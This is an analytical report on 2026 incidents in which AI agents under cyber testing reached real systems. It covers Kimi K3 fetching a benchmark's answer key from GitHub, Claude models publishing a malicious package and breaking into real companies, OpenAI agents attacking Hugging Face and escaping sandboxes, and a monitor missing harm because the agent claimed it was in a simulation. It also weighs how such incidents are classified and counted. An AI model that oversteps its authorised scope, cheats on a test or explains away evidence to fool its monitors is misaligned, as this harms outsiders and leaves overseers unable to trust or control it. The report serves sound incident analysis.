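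The post adds that the model's instructions gave the target's name and the internal addresses where it could find the simulated target. Anthropic had said that its prompt set no limits on where to look. Both can be true, since telling a model where the target is does not forbid it to look elsewhere. But a model with those addresses had some reason to doubt that a public website was the target, so the excuse is a little weaker than Anthropic's account alone suggests. The excuse is stronger in the four runs where the model had trouble reaching the simulated company.

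The single-scenario explanation is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's report. A clash of names explains the attacks on the company with the matching domain, but not the malicious package on PyPI or the scan of 9,000 targets, which Anthropic says arose in different scenarios. All three incidents involved an open connection, which is a fault in the environment rather than in one scenario's choice of name. If the environment was at fault, checking fictional names more carefully would not be enough to prevent a repeat.

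Security specialists made similar complaints in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that a shared root cause does not make several events one incident. He also noted that Irregular gives three accounts of the name clash: an oversight by staff, a domain too obscure to notice, and the chance that new domains appear after engineers design a test. Each implies a different remedy, and rechecking names before each run would directly address only the last. The post also gives no dates or criteria that outsiders could use to check the improvements, so it offers little independent support for Irregular's statement that the issue is resolved.

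### Kimi K3 and the answer key

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 cheated on a test without attacking anyone. Frontier Security was testing the model on a hacking task built with AISI's Inspect software. *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the model probed its network, found most sites blocked but GitHub still reachable, and downloaded the benchmark's public repository. It then read the answers from its own disk.

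Press coverage often described the event as an escape. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) did so in its headline, although the article says the escape "was not clever, exactly". Judged by whether an ordinary request would have succeeded, it was not an escape, because Kimi K3 used a standard command to request a public repository from GitHub and the sandbox let the request through.

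Choosing between the two remaining classes is harder. According to *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻, the sandbox's allow-list of websites for maintaining software packages included GitHub. If Frontier Security knowingly left GitHub open for packages, downloading the answers was misuse of granted access. If the company accepted the settings without realising they allowed this, the model used an unintended opening.

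Frontier Security and AISI disagree mainly about who was responsible for those settings. The startup said it had found a hole in the sandbox, and that Kimi K3 lacked the safeguards that would have stopped other advanced models from using it. *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that the test used Inspect's default sandbox. AISI called the startup's claims inaccurate and irresponsible, because users have to configure Inspect for their own needs and AISI publishes detailed guidance on doing so. Moonshot declined to comment to 每日经济新闻.

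AISI has the stronger argument on configuration. Whoever runs a test decides what the agent should be able to reach, and trying to download the answer key from inside the sandbox before the run would have exposed the gap. The complaint about the model remains, because it took answers it was meant to work out for itself. But Frontier Security's comparison with other models needs evidence from the same sandbox, and AISI had reported only weeks earlier that it found cheating in all its cyber capability tests. The absence of an attack also doesn't show that Kimi K3 is more restrained than the models at Irregular. Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) points out that the answers were freely available, so the model had no need to hack anything.

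### When testers ask for an escape

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which covers the model's testing and behaviour, reportedly describes a case in which testers asked a model to leave its sandbox and it then did more than they had asked. In the cases at Irregular, by contrast, agents violated the scope without escaping.

The model escaped the sandbox, because the sandbox was in force and the model got past it. The escape was not a scope violation, because the testers had requested it, as in SandboxEscapeBench. Someone who asks an agent to get out of a sandbox has agreed to the steps needed to get out and to whatever proof of success they requested, but further acts on the internet need separate permission. If the reports are accurate, the model's further acts were scope violations, even though the testers had authorised the escape that made them possible.

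### The cases by class

"Yes" in the last column means that the acts in a case belong to different classes. "Disputable" means that the class depends on what the testers intended, which is unclear from their accounts. The table includes AISI's test for comparison.

| Case | Escape | Unintended opening | Misuse of granted access | More than one class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May: message board on the mirror | No | Yes | Arguable, because OpenAI issued the credential | Disputable |
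| OpenAI, May: strangers' tokens used over permitted web access | No | Only if the web cache was meant for reading alone | Yes | Disputable |
| OpenAI, May and June: internet access and administrator control through flaws in the mirror | Yes | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, July: attack on Hugging Face | Yes | Yes, where agents only read what others had posted on the board | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, July: attacks on its own systems | Yes | Yes, when agents read a key left unprotected | No | Yes |
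| Anthropic's three incidents at Irregular | No | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI's incident at Irregular | No | Yes | No | No |
| Meta's incident at Irregular | No | Yes | No | No |
| Kimi K3 | No | If Frontier Security overlooked the route | If it left GitHub open knowingly | Disputable |
| Claude Mythos Preview, as reported | Yes, at the testers' request | No | No | No, but the further acts were scope violations |
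| AISI, July | No | No | Yes | No |

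## Deciding whether the agent's knowledge changes the verdict

All three incidents that Anthropic reported in July fall into the same class, because in each the model used a connection that someone had left open by mistake. But it seems odd to give all three the same verdict when the models explained their actions so differently. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that the internet it had reached was a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. The internal research model took its targets to be part of the exercise and stopped when it recognised a real company's name.

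Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the agent crossed a boundary, whether it knew the target was real, and whether it thought it had permission. A house-sitter who reads the letters on the desk may know they are private, or may think the owner left them as instructions. The owner loses the same privacy either way, but will want to respond differently in each case.

An agent can be right about whether a target is real but wrong about whether it is allowed to attack that target, as Opus 4.7 was. GPT-6 Astra sometimes showed the reverse, suspecting a simulation but attacking targets it had classified as out of scope.

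The table gives Anthropic's account of how the models in its four incidents treated the last two questions as they worked. All four crossed the authorisation boundary.

| Model | Was the target real? | Was it in scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | No, apart from brief doubts | Yes, as part of the simulation |
| Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes, because it was reachable and shared the fictional target's name |
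| Internal research model | No, until it recognised a real company | Yes, until the same point |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Hardly considered | Yes, as part of the exercise |

### Definition or diagnosis

There is a reasonable case for including the agent's knowledge in the definition of a breach. The models at Irregular had prompts that falsely stated they had no internet access, and "breach" suggests something worse than believing this. Using the same word for an honest mistake and a knowing attack misleads the public about the model, and may shift blame away from whoever misconfigured the test. In July, Anthropic wrote that whether an action is aligned or harmful depends on the model's understanding of its situation.

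That is plausible as a claim about alignment, or whether the model behaves as its developer intends. But an agent can still cross a boundary when it misunderstands where it is, and testers contain agents partly because agents misjudge things. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a security company's commentary on the incidents, points out that authorising a model to attack one target does not limit where it goes.

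A definition that depends on the agent's knowledge would also be unstable. Anthropic began contacting the affected companies on 27 July, about six weeks before it published a study that changed its view of what the models had believed. If the label had depended on those beliefs, Anthropic might have had to reclassify the same intrusions in September without learning anything new about what the models had done.

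The incentives are a worse problem. If an act doesn't count as a breach when the model sincerely believes it is in a simulation, a model that easily convinces itself of this will have fewer recorded breaches than one that thinks clearly. Developers would then get better breach figures from a trait they should be removing.

So the agent's knowledge helps explain a breach but affects the verdict only when an attempt fails. Logs can show that an agent got past a control. When a control refuses a request, however, the agent may have been trying to get out or may only have used a wrong address, and a reviewer needs some evidence of purpose to tell which. AISI's statement that no agent tried to break out of its sandbox therefore depends more on interpretation than a finding that no agent got out would.

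When diagnosing an incident, it is often more useful to ask what the agent should have concluded from the evidence it had than what it believed. A reviewer can check this against the transcript without deciding what counts as a belief in a language model. The answer also helps identify the fix. If a careful agent would have made the same mistake, the prompt or the environment needs fixing. If the agent knew the target was real but assumed it had permission, a clearer scope may help. An agent that explains away good evidence needs different training, and one that knows it is out of scope and continues needs a barrier it can't get past.

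### Anthropic's revised judgement

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the model during a test). The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they encountered were simulated. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the most recent of the three, had stopped by itself.

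The July post already gave reasons for doubt. Mythos 5 had written early on that publishing its malicious package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026, which was the correct year. Anthropic said that going as far as the model did fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed.

By 31 August, Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. In its September assessment, it called these issues biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify one's actions) and recklessness (a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm). Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

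Anthropic still calls the configuration error the proximate cause and thinks none of the incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment. The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real companies, and the models' reasoning helps explain why they attacked those companies. The July post was wrong to treat these as rival explanations. Anthropic also says the models never pursued goals beyond the exercise or tried to conceal what they did, and that the incidents are more severe cases of known failings rather than a new kind of misalignment.

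### Four ways to look for a belief

Anthropic's September assessment combined four methods, each with a known weakness:

- Reading the reasoning: researchers read the text that a model writes between its actions. Models don't always write down everything that influences them.
- Follow-up questions: researchers cut the transcript off at a chosen point, insert a question from a human and collect the model's answers. The wording of the question affects the answers.
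- Resampling: researchers edit the transcript, for example by adding evidence that a target is real, and run the model again from that point to see whether it acts differently. The model's earlier misbehaviour remains in the transcript and may carry it along.
- Interpretability: researchers use tools that translate the model's internal activity into words. One tool writes a paragraph about the activity at a given point, but it can make things up. Another measures how closely the activity resembles what usually precedes a particular word, which gives only single words to interpret.

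Anthropic trusts the first two most because researchers have the most experience with them, but both rely on the model to report its own reasons accurately. Resampling has an advantage for judging an incident because it tests what would have changed the agent's conduct. Other AI models graded most of the outputs, and Anthropic advises more caution about absolute rates than about comparisons between conditions.

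### Mythos 5 and the simulation

Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic showed each result from the run in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly said so for three results, about 1%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the copies had to answer the question, while the original model could ignore it and did so 27% of the time. But it described the remaining 72% of results as part of the simulation.

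Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, up to about 88% of its answers to follow-up questions acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published, more than a thousand actions later, almost none did. It admitted possible harm more often when the researchers described its answer as a private note that operators would not read (27% against 13%). When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it retreated from the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%.

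In resampled runs, adding realistic evidence just before the model committed to its plan raised how often it said the target might be real from about 11% of runs to 88%. It went on acting outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs regardless. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of runs.

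A reminder that only named systems were in scope also worked, but its effect faded quickly. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, and 40% if it came three turns earlier. This complicates the advice to put a clear scope in the prompt, because an agent may read the limit at the start and, hundreds of actions later, be committed enough to its course to override it. Anthropic measured the effect after the model had already chosen its course, so a limit in the original prompt may work better than these figures suggest. Repeating the limit during a long run would still be an easy precaution.

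The interpretability results are weak evidence that the model had unstated doubts about being in a simulation. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation, one tool found a signal that the environment was real. Anthropic considers such results inconclusive on their own, and it found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

Acknowledging that it might be attacking real systems made little difference to what Mythos 5 did. The evidence doesn't establish that the model knew the systems were real, but the finding about its behavior is firmer and probably more useful.

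### Opus 4.7 and permission

Opus 4.7 counted 433 users in the company's database, described them as real, and then read their data and deleted an account. It never relied on the idea that it was in a simulation. When asked, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When it claimed authorisation, it usually supposed that the company had some arrangement with the organisers.

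To find out which belief mattered, Anthropic varied them separately. With the unmodified transcript, the model acted against the company's site in about 69% of runs. Adding a registration record for a business several years old, which made the target look more real, left the rate at about 67%. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and in nearly all of those runs the model read rather than attacked. An explicit note in the user's instructions reduced the rate to zero.

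A clearer scope would probably have prevented this model's attack, but the unclear scope doesn't excuse it. Opus 4.7 questioned its authority in only 1.5% of reruns. Yet when Anthropic asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model acknowledged every time that the permission did not, so it could have worked this out itself had it considered the question.

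### The internal model's lucky stop

The research model's problems began when the test environment automatically shut down its target, which was set to run for only 24 hours. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It was biased in reading the evidence, though less than Mythos 5 was. It judged that 31% of the evidence pointed to a real system, while a separate copy that was shown the same items one at a time judged that 66% did.

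When Anthropic reran the model from the moment it recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. Its decision to stop in the incident, which looked reassuring in July, was therefore better than its usual behaviour in the same position. The model might still have stopped later in the other runs, if each new action gave it another chance to reconsider, but Anthropic could not tell.

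The model behaved very differently when Anthropic told it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. Near the point where the target went down, it then gave up within four turns every time. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's harness blocked the command. It tried to give up seven more times over the run. In between, it broke into an outsider's machine, collected credentials and read one person's private information. The faulty exit is only part of the explanation, because the model never questioned whether it was allowed to do these things. Anthropic is still less concerned about this case than about the other three.

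### AISI's investigation of the attack on the maintainer

AISI asked similar questions about the run in its own July test, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's project. It released its findings in October, alongside a separate assessment by Anthropic, and a paper followed in November 2026. The summary of the agent's earlier steps in that run called real people "personas". An agent that resumes from such a summary starts with the premise that those people are simulated.

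Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the agent submitted its code and replaced the misleading words. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account had existed long before the exercise, that the attack would affect real people, and that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets. They resumed the task from each version, with another AI model simulating the responses so that nothing reached the internet. For each model, they ran 25 attempts at each of nine levels of clarification, with a limit of 50 turns. Separately, they asked the models direct questions about the maintainer.

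After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued in all 25 runs that included all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section whose heading told it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Two details of the design make these figures less stark. "Continuing" includes preparing an attack as well as carrying one out. The edited summary still listed the attack as a next step, so the model's notes contradicted each other, and evaluators would normally put a prohibition in the prompt. Even so, a careful agent would stop if its notes conflicted about harming a stranger.

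Six of the seven models in the main comparison, all but Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of this pattern in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5). A definition of breach that depends on the agent's knowledge would have to specify which question to use to determine what the agent knows.

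The study also examined the models' reasons and lists 15 kinds of justification that do not support the conclusion drawn from them. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. In 17% it argued that no genuine exercise would authorise an attack on an outsider, so the outsider must be staged. This argument treats the wrongness of the attack as evidence that it is harmless. Every invalid justification the researchers observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 gave more of them as the attack went on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive is finishing the task.

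### Looking for a cause in training

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may favour models that reach whatever conclusion lets them complete a task. This is a hypothesis, because they had little information about how the developers trained the models. Anthropic's own training records don't support a simple version of it. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in one training phase and 2.0% late in it. If training had directly rewarded such reasoning, the rate should have risen.

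Anthropic now thinks that leaving one set of training exercises out of Mythos 5 was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour, though it has not found a definitive root cause. In these exercises, a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible, and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version with the exercises and one without. It released the version without them, which also had a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions, because staff found it more usable and its alignment scores were only slightly worse. In a later experiment, a version with more of these exercises averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale where 10 is worst, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

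### When a monitor believes the agent

An agent's written reasoning can mislead automated monitors as well as the people who study the agent afterwards. Anthropic tested whether its offline monitor, an AI model that reviews transcripts after a run, would have caught the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's references to a simulation led it to conclude that no real harm was occurring. When Anthropic hid the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%.

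Ignoring the reasoning would not work in every case. The same monitor would probably have missed the internal model's attack if that model had not written about the harm it had caused. It would be sensible to review the agent's behavior both with and without its reasoning, and to treat a large disagreement between the two reviews as a warning.

### How far the replications predict real conduct

Anthropic also built simulated hacking tasks whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, to see how often its models would misbehave from a fresh start. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model, for example, faked an identity, planted a malicious package, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. Out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and the newer Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

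These rates don't estimate how often the models would attack outsiders in ordinary tests or everyday use. The AI model running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real work presents an impossible task with ambiguous permission. In every harmful run, the tested model had also concluded, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. The experiment can't show whether a model would hold back in a real case or mistake that case for a fake one too.

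The ranking of models is somewhat more reliable, but it also has problems. In its June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the model's behaviour in pre-release tests as "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8". In the hacking replication, Opus 4.8 was severely harmful in 39% of runs, less than half Mythos 5's rate. Anthropic designed that replication around incidents that included Mythos 5's own, so it may be unusually good at exposing that model's weaknesses. Anthropic also ran a separate set of coding tasks that the models could not finish without testing the limits of a sandbox. It wrote that Mythos 5 was the most likely to try to escape, but its chart shows a higher rate for the older Sonnet 4.6 (70%) than for Mythos 5 (59%).

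It is also unclear why the newer models did better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic credits improved training while AISI points to the models' awareness of being tested, but AISI's position is more cautious. In their larger simulated study, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs and that newer Anthropic models did so much more often. They conclude that they can't tell whether the newer models are better aligned or better at detecting tests.

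The paper nevertheless recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. This is the right default because models also mistake real tasks for simulations outside tests. The paper cites an OpenAI finding that 0.76% of its models' internal working traffic contained signs that the model thought it was in a simulation.

### METR's unpublished investigation

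By early December 2026, METR had not published its investigation of Anthropic's incidents. The two organisations can extend their initial eight-week agreement.

Two other METR publications from the autumn are easy to mistake for it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on that risk report, without the wider access that Anthropic has since promised. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for it. The agreement on the incidents lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information with METR, but it doesn't settle what METR may publish.

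Outsiders can check some of Anthropic's work because it has released the transcript in which Mythos 5 published the malicious package. They can't repeat the interpretability analyses without access to the model's internal activity. For the Opus 4.7 and internal-model incidents, they have only Anthropic's account and the excerpts it chose.

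## Counting incidents, runs and actions

AISI's July test produced no escapes, one security incident, ten runs with unsanctioned actions, and 19 such actions. All four figures are correct, but each alone would give a very different impression of the test. Whoever counts has to choose a definition, a unit and a denominator, and decide how hard to search.

### What goes into a count

The definition determines which events qualify. AISI's zero counts agents that got past a barrier, while its 19 counts acts outside the intended scope.

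The count also depends on the unit. The AI Incident Database lists the attack on Hugging Face as a single entry, *Incident 1604*, although about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The database entry also mentions nearly one million shortened web links the agents created for the attack.

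Even the word "action" covers different things. AISI's 19 actions are episodes that reviewers picked out and grouped. The first of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions, as OpenAI describes it, combined a reused token, workarounds for account recovery and for request limits, and new accounts with outside services. Another reviewer could have counted these as four actions. Hugging Face's 17,600 actions are much smaller steps, so the counts don't mean that OpenAI's agents did about 900 times as much as AISI's.

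The number of victims also depends on what is counted. In the incident with the malicious Python package, Claude Mythos 5 broke into one company, but its code ran on 15 systems. Anthropic's internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. Anthropic's July total of three affected organisations leaves out those that were only scanned, which is reasonable if the total is meant to count unauthorised access.

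The choice of denominator can make the same count look large or small. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were about 58% of the 1,200 on the main message board, but no more than a few per cent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. AISI's runs contained 212,840 messages, according to Chaos Labs, which works out at one unsanctioned action per 11,200 messages. That rate is low, but one of the actions was part of an attack on a real software project.

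Finally, the count depends on how investigators search for incidents. The alarm at AISI led staff to one run, and they found the other nine only by reviewing all 122 runs, first with automated screening and then by hand. Waiting for victims to complain would have worked even less well in Anthropic's case, because the two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

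### Rates in AISI's test

AISI says both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so the other nine of the ten affected runs must have been Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
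| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

The last column uses Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, to give the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. The method assumes that the runs were independent.

The overall rate of 8.2% is the least useful figure in the table because it depends on how many runs each model got. If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, the overall rate would have been about 21%, even if every agent had behaved the same way.

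The zero for the other five models is also limited evidence that they behave better than Mythos 5. If AISI divided the 44 runs about evenly, each model had only about nine. A model as prone to unsanctioned actions as Mythos 5 would take none in nine runs about 12% of the time.

The 17 Mythos 5 actions came from nine runs, each with at least one action, so no single run can have had more than nine, which is under half of the 19. Yet AISI says the cases arose primarily from "a single sustained line of activity by one agent". Either "primarily" means the largest share, even if that is less than half, or the line of activity continued across runs. The second reading fits the fact that later agents picked up what an earlier one had left on GitHub.

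### Why the confidence intervals mislead

The formula treats runs as independent. In AISI's test, one agent's actions could change the odds for the next, even when the agents ran on different models. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reused a token that another developer's agent had left in public.

If one agent went out of scope by itself, and the agents in the other nine affected runs did so only because they found what earlier agents had left behind, then only one run in 122 went wrong independently. That is a rate of 0.8%, with an interval of roughly 0.1% to 4.5%. If instead all ten would have gone wrong anyway, the rate remains 8.2%. The truth is probably between these extremes, but the published interval of 4.5% to 14.4% covers only the second case.

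Which rate to use depends on the question. Someone estimating how readily a single agent breaks scope should try to remove the effect of material left by other agents, but someone planning another test in which many agents share an open internet connection should keep it, because that material is part of the danger. The rate in such a test may also rise with the number of runs, as more agents leave more material for others to find, so a correct rate for 122 runs might be too low for a thousand.

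AISI could partly separate the two by reporting one rate for runs that started before the first leftover appeared and another for runs that started afterwards. Preventing agents from seeing material from other runs would separate the two more cleanly, but that is difficult on a public site that every agent can reach.

AISI ended every active run when it discovered the attack, so an agent that might have gone out of scope later counts as having stayed in scope. The test also used two ranges and included some faulty prompts. If one model had more of those prompts than another, the comparison between them would be unfair. AISI warns that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and can't say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

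### Anthropic's two searches

Anthropic began reviewing its past tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had found three incidents by the next day. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The three incidents involved six runs. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same organisation in four of them, and Anthropic counted those four as one incident.

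The first search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set from tests that had also been online. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR. The missed transcripts contained the fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training exercises, the logs of subagents (helper agents that a main agent starts) and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

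The count had therefore risen from three incidents to four, and from six runs to seven. But dividing by the number of records searched gives a rate that falls steeply:

- July: 6 ÷ 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500.
- September: 7 ÷ 481,000,000, or about 1 in 69 million.

The second rate is about 2,900 times lower than the first, although Anthropic had found more incidents and no model had become safer. The rate fell because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of records, most of them from activities where an attack on an outsider was never likely. The units also differ slightly, since one run can produce several transcripts if the agent uses subagents.

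Dividing by the 9.2 million flagged transcripts gives a rate of about 1 in 1.3 million, which is no more meaningful, because the number flagged depends on how cautious the first scan was. If Anthropic had set the scan to flag twice as many transcripts, the rate would have halved.

A useful denominator would include only runs in which the incident could have happened, meaning hacking tests where the connection was open by mistake and the cyber safeguards were off. The number of such runs could change the rate a lot. Seven bad runs would be 0.1% of 7,000 but 10% of 70 (both totals are invented). Breaking the figure down by model and scenario would also help. For example, it matters a lot whether Anthropic ran the scenario behind the four Opus 4.7 attacks five times or five hundred.

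The length of a run also matters. Each of the seven runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. An agent in a 20-minute test has little opportunity to get stuck and start looking elsewhere, so a rate per hour of exposure might be more informative than a rate per run.

The second search fixed the first one's known failure, which was that it left out some of the relevant transcripts, but it could still have misclassified transcripts that it included. It found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four is a small test. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Mythos 5's talk of a simulation also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, and a model reviewing old transcripts might make the same mistake.

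The phrase "similar or worse severity" also sets a threshold. Anthropic's four incidents would not include an agent that used the open connection to read a public page, though the control-based classification would count this as using an unintended opening. AISI's threshold was lower, since its 19 actions include a tunnel that never worked. AISI also counted everything in its test as one incident, whereas Anthropic counted four in the environments of a single testing partner. Anthropic might have reported one under AISI's convention. The numbers of affected runs are more comparable, with ten for AISI and seven for Anthropic.

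### The summer's disclosures by class

The next table tallies the disclosures that OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI, Meta and Frontier Security's test of Kimi K3 produced between 21 July and 9 September. It counts them in four ways:

- By operator: all events in test environments run by the same organisation count once.
- As announced: each incident counts once if the developer or tester presented it as one. OpenAI's series of events from May to July, including the break-in at Modal's customer, is a single incident.
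- By episode: OpenAI's series is split into its separate stages.
- By run: each agent or run that took part counts once.

| Class | By operator | As announced | By episode | By run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | 1 | 1 | 4 | About 700 |
| Unintended opening | 2 | 7 | 8 | At least 10 |
| Misuse of granted access | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 4 | 9 | 14 | About 720 |

The seven unintended openings in the second column are Anthropic's four incidents, one incident each for OpenAI and Meta at Irregular, and the Kimi K3 incident. eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* reports that Irregular said Meta's case involved no sandbox escape. The first column groups all the Irregular cases.

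Counted separately, the events in OpenAI's series include four escapes: internet access in May, the takeover of the package mirror in June, the attack on Hugging Face, and the attacks on OpenAI's own systems. The count also includes the message board, as an unintended opening, and the use of strangers' tokens, as misuse of granted access.

The last column is the roughest. It counts all 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face under "escape", although some may only have read what others had stolen. It also leaves out OpenAI's other episodes, and it counts one run each for Kimi K3 and for the OpenAI and Meta cases at Irregular, which is an assumption.

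The total ranges from 4 to about 720, and the choice of unit also changes which problem looks most common. Of the nine incidents as announced, seven (78%) were unintended openings, which suggests that testers mainly need to check their network settings. When the same events are counted by run, about 97% fall under escape, which suggests that testers mainly need stronger barriers. The count by operator shows no dominant class, and it is probably the best guide for deciding what to repair because each operator had a different fault to fix.

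With only nine incidents, the classification of one case can matter. If Frontier Security knowingly left GitHub open to Kimi K3, that case moves to misuse of granted access, and the second column becomes one, six and two. A count of escapes alone would include one of the nine incidents, while a count of scope violations would include at least eight, and all nine if taking the answers broke the terms of Kimi K3's test.

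Extending the period by less than three weeks would add enough incidents to dominate the table. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed dozens more incidents affecting outsiders (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). Agents had posted online 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. They had also read US Census data with public keys, and OpenAI expects its review to take months (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*). Its total is therefore provisional, and comparing it with the totals of companies that have searched less would penalise OpenAI for searching more.

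Companies also have to decide whether an event similar to earlier ones counts as a new incident. Earlier in September, OpenAI confirmed only after a Reuters report that its agents had taken over a German wiki. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described the episode as misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed and said that the industry had no standard for disclosing such events. Two events with the same cause can have different victims, so a count meant to show who was affected should include both.

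### METR's 44 incidents

Another widely quoted figure, 44 incidents, comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. According to The Decoder's summary, they include sandbox escapes, but also faked results and agents that gave themselves extra privileges. Many of the 44 did not happen in tests.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* explains the inclusion rule. An incident qualifies if an agent deliberately took steps that were clearly against its user's intention. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. The incidents came from three places:

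- 18 came from METR's own tests of what models can do.
- 24 came from public documents. METR had an AI agent search for them and included every individual incident described in enough detail. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21, and an OpenAI blog post supplied three.
- 2 came from companies that shared them anonymously.

The rule was stricter for some sources than for others. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating, and picked the 18 that seemed most interesting after what it calls a "quick and ad-hoc review". If it had included all of them, the total would have been over 126. The public incidents were not selected for interest, but they include only cases that somebody published.

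The catalogue is a poor basis for comparing companies. Anthropic's system cards account for 48% of it, possibly only because Anthropic describes its models' misbehaviour in more detail than its competitors do. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. The catalogue also has no denominator, so its 44 entries don't show how often agents misbehave.

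The catalogue is more useful for showing what kinds of misbehaviour occur. METR scored each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its scope, and for deception. It found elements of both in 25 cases, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases. This is partly a result of how METR collected them, since an agent that had erased its traces would be less likely to appear in the catalogue.

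The words "deliberately" and "knowingly" also make the count depend on the agent's state of mind. Opus 4.7's attack on a company it recognised as real might be hard to include under METR's rule, because the model thought it had permission. Including Mythos 5's malicious package would depend on what the model believed about its environment, and the evidence on that is mixed. A count of scope violations would include both incidents regardless of what the models believed.

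### How public databases count

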